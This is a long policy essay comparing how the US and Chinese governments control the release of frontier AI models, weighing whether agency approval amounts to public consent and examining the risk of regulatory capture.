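A bank that gets a powerful model two weeks early can use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own software while other banks wait. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose who got early access. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that a new government programme called Gold Eagle would have the White House decide which companies could use new models. The executive order does not define "trusted partner", so a small firm that writes hospital software has no published criteria to meet and no right to appeal if officials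 leave it out. These gaps weaken the case that moving the choice from companies to an elected government is progress toward a public mandate.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework in early August and discussed it with more than ten companies at a closed White House meeting on 4 August. According to Gao (2026) in *White House Summons AI Giants to Closed-Door Meeting*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, officials shared the details only with the companies that attended. They also told the companies that the government would not test open-weight models for now. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview.

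The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, since it applies to the only releases that nobody can reverse. It makes more sense on legal and industrial policy grounds. Export rules mostly don't cover published software, so officials would have less power to back up a request, and American companies are competing with free Chinese models.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to see the framework. Its page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), says the administration had not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or the companies taking part. The government soon released 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing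 Framework* reported that the White House declined at the end of October to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the September accord, but it did not replace the framework. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* treats the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. A developer with a powerful new closed model still faces a review whose rules the public cannot read, and the Commerce Department has already shown it is willing to use export law.

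### Is this a licence?

Adam Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government sets the standard, chooses the early users and influences the release date. It doesn't need to order companies to take part, because they have all seen what happened to Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats GPT-5.6 as the decisive evidence. Until then, officials might have been singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Defense Department. Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, also calls the arrangement an informal licensing regime.

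The White House denies that companies need government permission to release their models. "No such permission is required or granted", an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release them. The official pointed to the clause in the executive order that disclaims licensing.

Both sides are partly right. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic imposed a licensing requirement in the strict sense, at least for foreign users, and threatened prosecution. But no known law barred OpenAI from selling GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and the company described its cooperation as voluntary. Still, the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had strong reasons to agree. In practice this was very close to licensing, except that the government never had to justify a refusal.

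The evidence for a permanent regime is weaker and comes mostly from two models in one summer. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos, not because they wanted tighter control in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary system could have gaps if major developers refuse to join. It is hard to know whether any have refused, because the administration has not disclosed who takes part.

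### Registration in China

China's rules have a much longer record. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship, led the seven government bodies that issued them. The measures apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any general chatbot, must pass a security assessment and register before it opens.

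The company first assesses its own service. It then applies to the CAC's provincial office with the results, a description of its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Local officials review the file and test the model themselves before sending the application to the national CAC for a decision. A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

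A technical standard published in February 2024 sets the tests and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, support for separatism and damage to the country's image. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It must draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to these must be acceptable.

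Under the standard, the company must also test when the model refuses to answer. It draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It also draws at least 300 questions that the model should answer on sensitive subjects such as Chinese history, religion and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. A developer therefore can't pass with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether, because the chatbot has to give the approved kind of answer. In November 2025, a national standard replaced this document but kept the same general approach.

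The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and about 700 or more by the end of 2025, so the system is compatible with a large and fast-growing industry. Despite its precise numbers, though, the system is not fully predictable. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first review for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers for advice, made adjustments and passed months later on its second attempt.

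The measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it for its own AI research without registering. Because the measures regulate services, a company that only publishes a model's weights probably does not have to register either, but anyone who builds a public chatbot on those weights in China does. Officials in both countries review what companies sell but mostly leave published weights and internal research alone. Lutnick's ban went a little further by stopping Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models.

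### The five tests in both countries

China's system has a firmer basis in enacted law, at least formally. The agencies that wrote the 2023 measures based them on statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law. Trump's order cites no statute for reviewing models, and Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have made the review compulsory without one. The export ban probably had a statutory basis, but Congress wrote the statute to control what foreigners get and never voted to let the Commerce Secretary decide which chatbots Americans could use.

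Both governments avoid the word "licence" for their reviews of new models, although Lutnick used it in his letters to Anthropic about the export ban. Chinese officials call registration a "filing", perhaps because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create new licences through their own rules. A Chinese chatbot still cannot lawfully be released to the public until registration is complete.

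China is also far ahead of the United States in publishing the standard that models must meet, so a start-up in Shanghai can count its test questions and calculate its refusal rate before it applies. An American developer can ask the government whether its model is a covered frontier model, but the public cannot see where the threshold lies or what happens to a model that crosses it. When Lutnick stopped Anthropic's Fable 5, no published rule specified how resistant to misuse the model had to be.

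The Chinese standard also shows a weakness in this test, because a rule can be clear and public and still work against the people it governs. Much of the standard protects the government from criticism, and citizens can read in it why they have no chatbot that will discuss the Communist Party's faults.

Neither country gives the public a hearing on a particular model. The CAC did publish a draft of its measures in April 2023 and took comments for a month, and the final version was noticeably milder. The draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version calls on companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The Trump administration offered less consultation. Its order calls for a framework designed "with AI developers" and mentions no one else. Hospitals that depended on Fable 5, and people who thought it too dangerous to sell, had no formal way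 to give the Commerce Department their views.

Foreigners had even less say in the ban, although it was aimed at them. Canada, for example, could not take part in the decision and could only look for other suppliers. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

The American system provides almost no reviewable reasons for its decisions. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public comment and judicial review. Anthropic could still have sued on constitutional grounds, as it did over the Defense Department's blacklisting, but it complied and negotiated. A judge would have found it even harder to review OpenAI's case,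 because the government denies that it required permission. In China a company can in principle sue an agency, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and few companies would want to sue the regulator that must approve their next product.

Both governments can easily withdraw an AI service, but it is hard for the public in either country to make them do so. The CAC can order a service to suspend operations, and Lutnick took two models off the market in an evening. Only Americans can vote out the people responsible, and a new Congress or president could end the current system. This is the one test on which the United States is clearly ahead of China, but the framework's secrecy weakens that advantage. Voters can use it well only if they know what officials have approved, refused or demanded in return.

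A government can control the release of AI models without giving the public a say. The American government gained much of that control in about five weeks, without a new statute, and China has run its system for more than three years without competitive elections. In both countries, a developer now has to satisfy officials before it sells an important new closed model to the public. People who object to the model, or who badly need it, still depend on those officials agreeing with them.

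## Whether approval by an agency counts as public consent

A patient can refuse an operation, and the surgeon then may not perform it. Public consent can't work that way, because some people will object to any decision about frontier AI and the law will bind them anyway. To claim that an agency's approval of a model amounts to public consent is to claim that the agency acts with the people's authority, even over those who disagree. The argument has five premises:

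1. Decisions that impose large risks or changes on everyone need authority from the people affected.
2. An elected legislature can give that authority.
3. The legislature can pass the decision to an agency.
4. The agency's standard covers what the public cares about.
5. Hearings, published reasons and judicial review keep the agency answerable.

K. Sabeel Rahman, an American legal scholar, thinks regulation can give people this kind of authority but often fails to. In *Democracy Against Domination* (2017), he draws on Progressive Era thinkers such as Louis Brandeis and John Dewey to argue that a company dominates people when it has power over their lives that they can't contest, however well it behaves. He thinks handing the problem to insulated experts creates another such power, so he wants affected groups to have a formal place inside agencies. Nicholas Bagley, also a legal scholar, worries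 about the drawbacks of such arrangements. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), he argues that agencies earn legitimacy largely by doing their work well, and that extra procedure often helps well-funded opponents stop them.

### Who has to agree

Almost every decision affects someone, so the first premise needs a limit. A new bakery can ruin an older one across the street, and few people think the older baker should have a vote on it. Liberals add that a company using its own property and making lawful contracts needs no mandate and should only be liable for the harm it causes. But liability can't do much about a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and people who never bought its product would die too. The case for public authority is therefore much stronger for training, internal use and publishing weights than for the price of access.

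Congress can speak for Americans, who are about 4 percent of the world's population. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in a 2007 article that giving a say to everyone affected by a decision would, if applied consistently, give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything. Other governments can decide whether a company may sell a model in their countries, but they can't block the effects of an accident that starts in a data centre in Texas, or keep out weights that anyone can download.

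A treaty could give foreigners more of a say, and Americans may be fairly open to one. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and asked whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership, although most of the sample also wanted the United States to lead in AI. The question was about running AI systems, so it is only indirect evidence about who should license them.

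Elections are also a blunt way for Americans to instruct Congress. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, Semafor, 2026) reported a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for a group that the AI safety campaigner Alex Bores had launched. Voters of both parties agreed that the public should decide the future of AI, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. Someone who votes on inflation can't use the same vote to tell Congress how large a training run should be. Congress has the authority to act on AI, but its inaction is poor evidence that people accept what developers are doing.

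### From Congress to an agency

Like Locke, Philip Hamburger argues in *Is Administrative Law Unlawful?* (2014) that the people gave lawmaking power to the legislature, in this case Congress, which may not pass it on. Jerry Mashaw took the opposite view in *Prodelegation* (1985), arguing that voters choose a president partly for how the administration will use its discretion. A broad statute can therefore let an agency respond to a new majority instead of holding it to the detailed wishes of an old one. Mashaw's argument suits a fast-changing technology, provided voters know what the agency is doing.

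Judges have mostly allowed Congress to delegate lawmaking power. 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court struck down federal statutes for giving too much of it to the executive. One of those statutes let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" for the president to approve, with almost no guidance on what was fair. A law that let AI developers write their own safety standards for an official to approve, without a statutory test, would look uncomfortably similar. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices upheld a telephone subsidy scheme that a private company helps to run, because Congress had set limits and the FCC kept the final decisions. A law that used private verifiers should survive if it also set limits and left the final decisions to an agency.

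Officials would have more trouble finding a power to license AI developers in an old statute, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. This helps the argument that agency approval counts as public consent, since it leaves the question of licensing to a body that people elect.

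In *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), Justice John Paul Stevens told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, partly because agencies answer to an elected president and judges have no constituency. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves, although Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term.

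Suppose Congress required a licence for models with "dangerous capabilities" and left the phrase undefined. A judge with life tenure would now decide what it covers. Congress could avoid this by telling the agency to define the phrase, but then officials would make the choice rather than elected representatives. Congress could keep the choice by defining the phrase in the statute, but the definition might no longer fit the technology in two years.

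The Supreme Court has also changed who controls the heads of agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law, and by law a president could dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members without alleging any of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices held the restriction unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it.

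Roberts's reasoning was about public authority. He relied on James Madison's "chain of dependence", in which officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community. An official whom the president can't dismiss breaks that chain.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can't stop a president from dismissing members of a commission without cause if the commission writes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them. Almost any useful AI regulator would do at least one of these things. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court also upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack. *Slaughter* doesn't affect state utility commissions, and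 it changes little for the bills that give power to the Commerce Secretary, whom a president could already dismiss.

*Slaughter* makes it clearer whom to blame for a bad approval, because a president can no longer say that the commissioners were beyond presidential control. It also removes a protection against the kind of pressure ABC faced over its licences. Americans vote once every four years on everything a president does, so they have very little power to object to how one AI model is handled.

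Congress could require a supermajority of commissioners, so that at least one member from the minority party had to agree. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could slow an agency or stop it from acting. Under minimum attendance rules, a president could also prevent votes by dismissing members until too few remained. Developers could then release no models if each one needed approval, or all of them if the agency's silence counted as approval.

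### What "safe enough" leaves undecided

Suppose Alder, the large developer in the earlier example, applies to release a model that can run a call centre. Government testers find that the model won't help anyone build a weapon and that Alder can keep it under control, so the agency approves it. The agency has not decided whether call-centre workers should lose their jobs over two years or twenty, or whether a company that supplies AI to half the country's banks should also handle those banks' customer complaints. Its statute might not let it consider either question.

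*A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports an October survey in which 84 percent of voters said that AI threatens American workers. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 25 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, and about the same share wanted it to keep AI under human control. A safety licence would deal with only the second of these.

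The pace of AI development is especially easy to overlook when an agency reviews one model at a time. The agency could approve ten models in a row, each slightly more capable than the last, and judge each time whether the new model is too dangerous without ever deciding how fast the company should increase capabilities. The SAFE AI Act's proposed limits on the growth of capabilities would at least require someone to make that decision.

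Supporters of safety licensing can reply that no permit settles everything. A building permit is valid even though it doesn't set the rent. This is fair, but it means approval would show only that the public had accepted a model's risks. Other laws would have to deal with jobs and economic power. Antitrust law covers some of the concerns about economic power, but Congress has passed no law on the pace of AI development.

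Even the finding on safety requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Evaluators might estimate that a model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but somebody still has to decide whether that is low enough. The philosopher Henry Richardson argued in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) that agencies constantly decide which goals to pursue while appearing to decide only how to pursue them, and that citizens need to share in that reasoning. Congress could write the acceptable level of risk into the statute. If it leaves the level to experts, the public will have consented only to let them choose it, which is a weaker kind of consent.

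### Who takes part, and who can sue

Anyone may comment on a federal rule, but most comments on technical rules come from people whose job is to write such comments. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that businesses had written more than half of the comments.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) found that industry took part far more than public interest groups in making 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Industry submitted about 81 percent of the comments on an average rule, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. Before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals, industry had an average of about 84 recorded contacts with it per rule, and public interest groups had fewer than one. The agency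 may therefore have been talking to companies for years before an ordinary citizen can comment.

AI rules would probably attract more comments than pollution limits for a particular kind of factory, but many might be fake. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on net neutrality in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced about 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student on the other side of the debate had submitted 7.7 million. A language model could now word every comment differently, which would make such campaigns harder to detect. In any case, agencies have to answer significant arguments rather than count comments as votes, so a million comments making the same argument give an agency only one argument to answer.

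The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35 percent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal for the public to comment on, often by invoking the good cause exception.

Judicial review also favors developers over objectors. Federal courts hear suits only from people who have suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury. A developer whose application is rejected has such an injury, but someone who objects to an approval may not. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that doctors who opposed looser rules for an abortion drug could not sue, because they neither prescribed nor used it. Someone who fears that a newly licensed model slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe would probably fail as well, because the injury is uncertain and everybody shares the risk.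 Hardly anyone could then challenge a wrongful approval.

Formal rights therefore do little to make an agency accountable unless someone has the money, information and legal standing to use them. WLBT's viewers had to win two appeals to be heard properly. Electricity customers do better in states that pay a consumer advocate to represent them in every important case, which is close to what Rahman recommends. An AI statute could create a similar office, give it access to confidential test results and let it appeal approvals.

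### Agency time and release dates

OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, or about one version number every eight weeks. Agencies take much longer to make rules. The GAO found in 2009 that 16 federal rules it examined had taken about four years on average, and in 2012 that workplace safety standards had taken more than seven.

| Proceeding | Length | New versions in that time, at one every eight weeks |
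|---|---|---|
| Comment period on a proposed rule | often 60 days | 1 |
| Electricity rate case | 8 to 12 months | 4 to 6 |
| Wisconsin power plant certificate | up to 360 days | 6 |
| Federal rule, GAO's 2009 sample | about 4 years | 26 |
| Federal workplace safety standard | more than 7 years | more than 45 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because an agency would write its main rules once, not for every model, and many new versions change too little to need a full review. But if every version needed approval, six developers releasing at OpenAI's rate would still file about 39 applications a year. If each took 360 days, the agency would have almost 40 cases open at once, most of them about models the companies had already improved on.

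Setting a general standard in advance would save the most time, because the public would comment on the standard and officials would only check each model against it. But people would have to comment before they knew which models it would allow.

Such rules also go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly used too little training compute to be covered by SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its abilities came partly from the time it spent working on each answer. Each time the agency updated the threshold, it would have to either reopen public comment or make the change without the public.

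Deadlines would force the agency to decide quickly, but a short comment period favours organisations that already employ experts. A nurses' union can't find someone to assess a 300-page test report in ten days. Deadlines can also make decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that medicines approved just before a legal deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though officials at the Food and Drug Administration disputed the data.

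If the law forbade release until the agency agreed, the agency's slowness would no longer favour the developer, and objectors could take their time. The delay would hurt patients or businesses that needed the model, and competitors could file objections just to prolong it. Bagley's worry applies directly here, because the more hearing rights Congress granted, the easier it would be to block a good model. The agency might respond by cutting hearings short, but the public would then lose the participation that had justified the delay.

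Emergency suspension with later review is the fastest remedy. It suits a model that is already causing harm, but the public would take part last, if at all. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would expire after 45 days, which is shorter than many comment periods. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the bill provides none for a hospital that relied on the model or for people living near a water plant the model had attacked.

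Early notice of training runs would give the agency more time for its tests, and it would also let the public comment on the most capable models during training. A three-month run would leave room for a 60-day comment period without delaying the release. People would be commenting on forecasts, since nobody would yet know what the model could do. After the final tests, the public advocate could examine the results and object within a few days. The public would lose its open hearing at the last stage and would have to trust an official to speak for it. That seems a reasonable exchange for release decisions, but nobody can undo the publication of weights, so a full hearing would be worth the longer wait there.

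### Polls on licensing and utility rules

Pollsters have asked Americans several questions about ideas close to licensing. *AI Toplines* (2026) is a poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that favours stronger regulation. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is from Verasight, a survey company. The main evidence on public utility rules is the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023), which is more than three years old.

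| Poll | Sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Should government safety review before public release be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
| AIPI | Same | Formal review before wide release, or relying mostly on companies' own tests? | Formal review 68%, companies' tests 20%, not sure 12% |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Should the federal government have authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk? | Support 80% |
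| Verasight | Same | Who should have the final say when government and companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | 1,006 adults, 8–11 September 2023 | Should the government regulate Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud computing as public utilities? | Support 76% |

The wording of the poll questions matters. Under the "required review" option in AIPI's question, companies would have to let the government check their most advanced models before the public could use them. This is a duty to take a test, as in S. 2938, and the question does not specify what happens to a model that fails. The question on formal review first mentioned a process "similar to how new drugs are reviewed before they go on the market", a comparison that makes review look good to anyone who trusts their medicines. Verasight's question on blocking is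 the closest to a licence, but its premise is that someone has already found a risk. In the dispute over Fable 5, which was off the market when Verasight did its survey, Anthropic contested the finding of risk. Fifty-six percent of respondents said they didn't know enough to have an opinion on whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the model's safety.

AIPI's polling also shows how much the alternatives offered affect people's answers. When the choice was between a temporary ban on building more powerful AI and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the safety measures. An advocate could accurately cite either 63 or 21 percent support for a ban. Together, the answers suggest that most people want binding rules but far fewer insist on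 a halt.

The utility result applies to cloud companies, so it is almost no evidence about price controls or duties to serve for model developers. The Economic Security Project's *New Poll* (2023), a press release on the same survey, describes the firms as controlling "the enormous cloud computing processing power AI requires", which makes regulation sound natural. The Accelerator was promoting utility rules when it commissioned the poll. The poll's result fits the finding that cloud computing is the best candidate for utility status, but respondents had probably not considered rate cases or guaranteed returns before answering.

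Americans agree much less about who should regulate AI than about whether anyone should. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten registered voters wanted careful development, with little agreement on who should oversee it. In the September poll that Labow describes, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Democratic-aligned polling project Navigator Research, found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), a Harris survey for a Harvard centre found that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Congress could still create such an agency, but after *Slaughter* it probably couldn't stop a president from dismissing every member from the other party.

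## Regulatory capture

An agency can have a clear statute, hold hearings and explain its decisions, and still serve the companies it regulates. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. An industry can do this while legislators are writing a law or when an agency applies it.

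### What capture is not

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision, and it often helps. If Alder, the fictional large developer in the licensing example, tells an agency that a hacking test mistakes harmless code for an attack, the agency can fix the test and everyone benefits. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count industry influence as capture only if it leads to an outcome against the public interest.

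A regulator can also agree with a company because the company is right. An AI developer profits when an agency approves its model, whether or not the approval is correct, so the profit alone is not evidence of capture. A useful check for capture is whether the agency would have reached the same decision on evidence that the developer had neither supplied nor selected.

Political control by a president differs from capture. The FCC's early review of ABC's licences followed pressure from President Trump, and the regulated company was the target. But the two problems can overlap. Since *Slaughter*, a company that wins over the president may no longer need to win over a commission. The company has captured the agency through the White House if the president then tells the agency to drop an investigation.

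Scholars disagree about whether bribery counts as regulatory capture. *Regulatory Capture: Sources and Solutions* classifies bribes and promises of a later job as corruption, not capture. Carpenter and Moss use a broader definition that includes capture by any method, including campaign money and job offers.

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better to scrap or replace it. Suppose an AI agency prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year at a cost of $1 billion, and developers persuade it to drop a test that would have prevented another $3 billion. This capture is weak, because abolishing the agency would leave the public $9 billion a year worse off.

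In the older kind of capture, established firms use rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They think most of the plausible cases in recent decades are corrosive.

### From Bernstein's life cycle to a standard of proof

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described four stages in the life of a regulatory commission. In gestation, which can last decades, anger at some abuse builds until Congress passes a law, usually a vague compromise. In youth, the commission is zealous but inexperienced, and companies fight it in court while the public and Congress lose interest. In maturity, it avoids conflict, follows its own precedents and starts to treat the industry's health as its job. In old age, it mostly protects existing firms, until a scandal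 starts the cycle again.

Bernstein drew partly on an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while increasingly taking the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is only one lawyer's prediction and does not show what the commission did.

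Bernstein's life cycle of regulatory agencies is a fair warning for AI, since public attention after the Hugging Face break-in may lead to a strong law and then fade. But some agencies get tougher with age, as the Federal Trade Commission did in the 1970s, and Bernstein's stages don't explain why.

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually seek regulation from the start, because only a government can legally compel people. An industry may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or help with fixing prices. Limits on new competitors are often worth more than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had never allowed a new major airline to start.

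Voters put up with regulatory capture because each of them loses little. If a rule costs each of 300 million people $1 a year and gives each of three companies $100 million a year, hardly anyone will spend an evening fighting it, while each company can afford to spend millions defending it.

Stigler's main evidence came from limits on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. The first two patterns fit Stigler's theory well, but a public-spirited official would also choose looser limits where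 the roads were better.

Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". An essay in ProMarket praises the article but says it overclaims, especially in calling industry control of regulation the general rule.

Carpenter and Moss object to a method Stigler recommended, which was to work out the purpose of a regulation from who gains by it. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They ask for three things before anyone concludes that an industry has captured a regulator:

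1. A baseline: an account of the public interest specific enough that somebody could show it to be wrong.
2. A shift: evidence that policy moved away from that baseline and toward what the industry wanted.
3. Action and intent: evidence that the industry deliberately sought the shift, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting this standard, though they find the proof of the industry's role incomplete even there. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition exceptionally demanding. Some capture will go unproven under it, because companies rarely write down that they are working against the public. The standard is right for judging an accusation, but a legislature designing a new agency has no reason to wait for that much proof before adding safeguards.

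### Which states regulated electricity first

Jarrell's *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978), one of the best-known tests of these ideas, compared states that adopted regulation between 1912 and 1917 with those that adopted it later. If states had created commissions to protect customers from monopolies, the states with the highest prices should have adopted regulation first.

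*A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* (Geddes 1992) summarises the results. Before regulation, the states that introduced it early had prices 45 percent lower than those that introduced it later, profits 30 percent lower and output per person 25 percent higher, after allowing for differences in demand and costs. Jarrell attributed much of the gap to cities that had let several electricity companies compete. After the early states introduced commissions, their prices rose by 25 percent and their profits by 40 percent.

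Electricity was generally getting cheaper, so these figures are compatible with the slower fall in prices that Lyon and Wilson describe if the 25 percent is relative to what prices would otherwise have been.

The results could have other explanations. Some cities threatened to let in competitors unless a company paid bribes, and others could force a company to lower its prices after it had sunk its money into a plant. Utilities might have wanted state commissions because they were more honest than the cities, and higher prices might have paid for new plants that customers needed. Lyon and Wilson cite a 2006 study by Christopher Knittel, which found that states also tended to regulate early if they were short of generating capacity and few homes had electricity. Unusually low prices also tend to rise toward the average with or without a change in the law.

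Lyon and Wilson's finding on construction counts against the idea that higher prices paid for new plants, and so favours capture.

The electricity case fits the three-part test fairly well. Cheap and plentiful power is a reasonable baseline, and prices, profits and construction all moved the wrong way. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, publicly called for state regulation and exclusive territories in 1898, which is evidence of intent. But progressive reformers also wanted commissions, so it is hard to know how much of the change the utilities caused.

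### How it could happen with AI

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts on AI policy, mostly in the United States, including congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. They did not contact anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9.

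Most of the experts did not think that AI companies had already captured American policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The sample was small and not random, and the findings reflect what experts believed, not what companies' influence had achieved. They still suggest that the debate about capture in AI, which is mostly about licences that shut out newcomers, neglects corrosive capture, in which companies weaken or prevent regulation.

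*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws on news articles published around major AI events. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is good evidence that companies use a tactic, but it can rarely show that the tactic changed a rule.

A utility commission can send an engineer to inspect a power plant, but an AI agency may depend on the developer for the model, its training records and an explanation of strange test results. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and regulators' lack of knowledge all make capture more likely. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of OpenAI disclosing much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A developer can mislead an agency without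 lying, by choosing which tests to run and which results to explain first. An agency that reran even a tenth of the tests on its own computers would be much harder to mislead.

Hiring can lead to regulatory capture because very few people understand both AI and government, and officials who write the first rules know that developers will want to hire them. In 2023 a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer went to Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Anthropic has announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar will be its first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar had co-led the group of experts whose report informed California's 2025 law on frontier developers, and wrote a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book on how to prevent capture. These moves don't show that either person did a future employer any favours.

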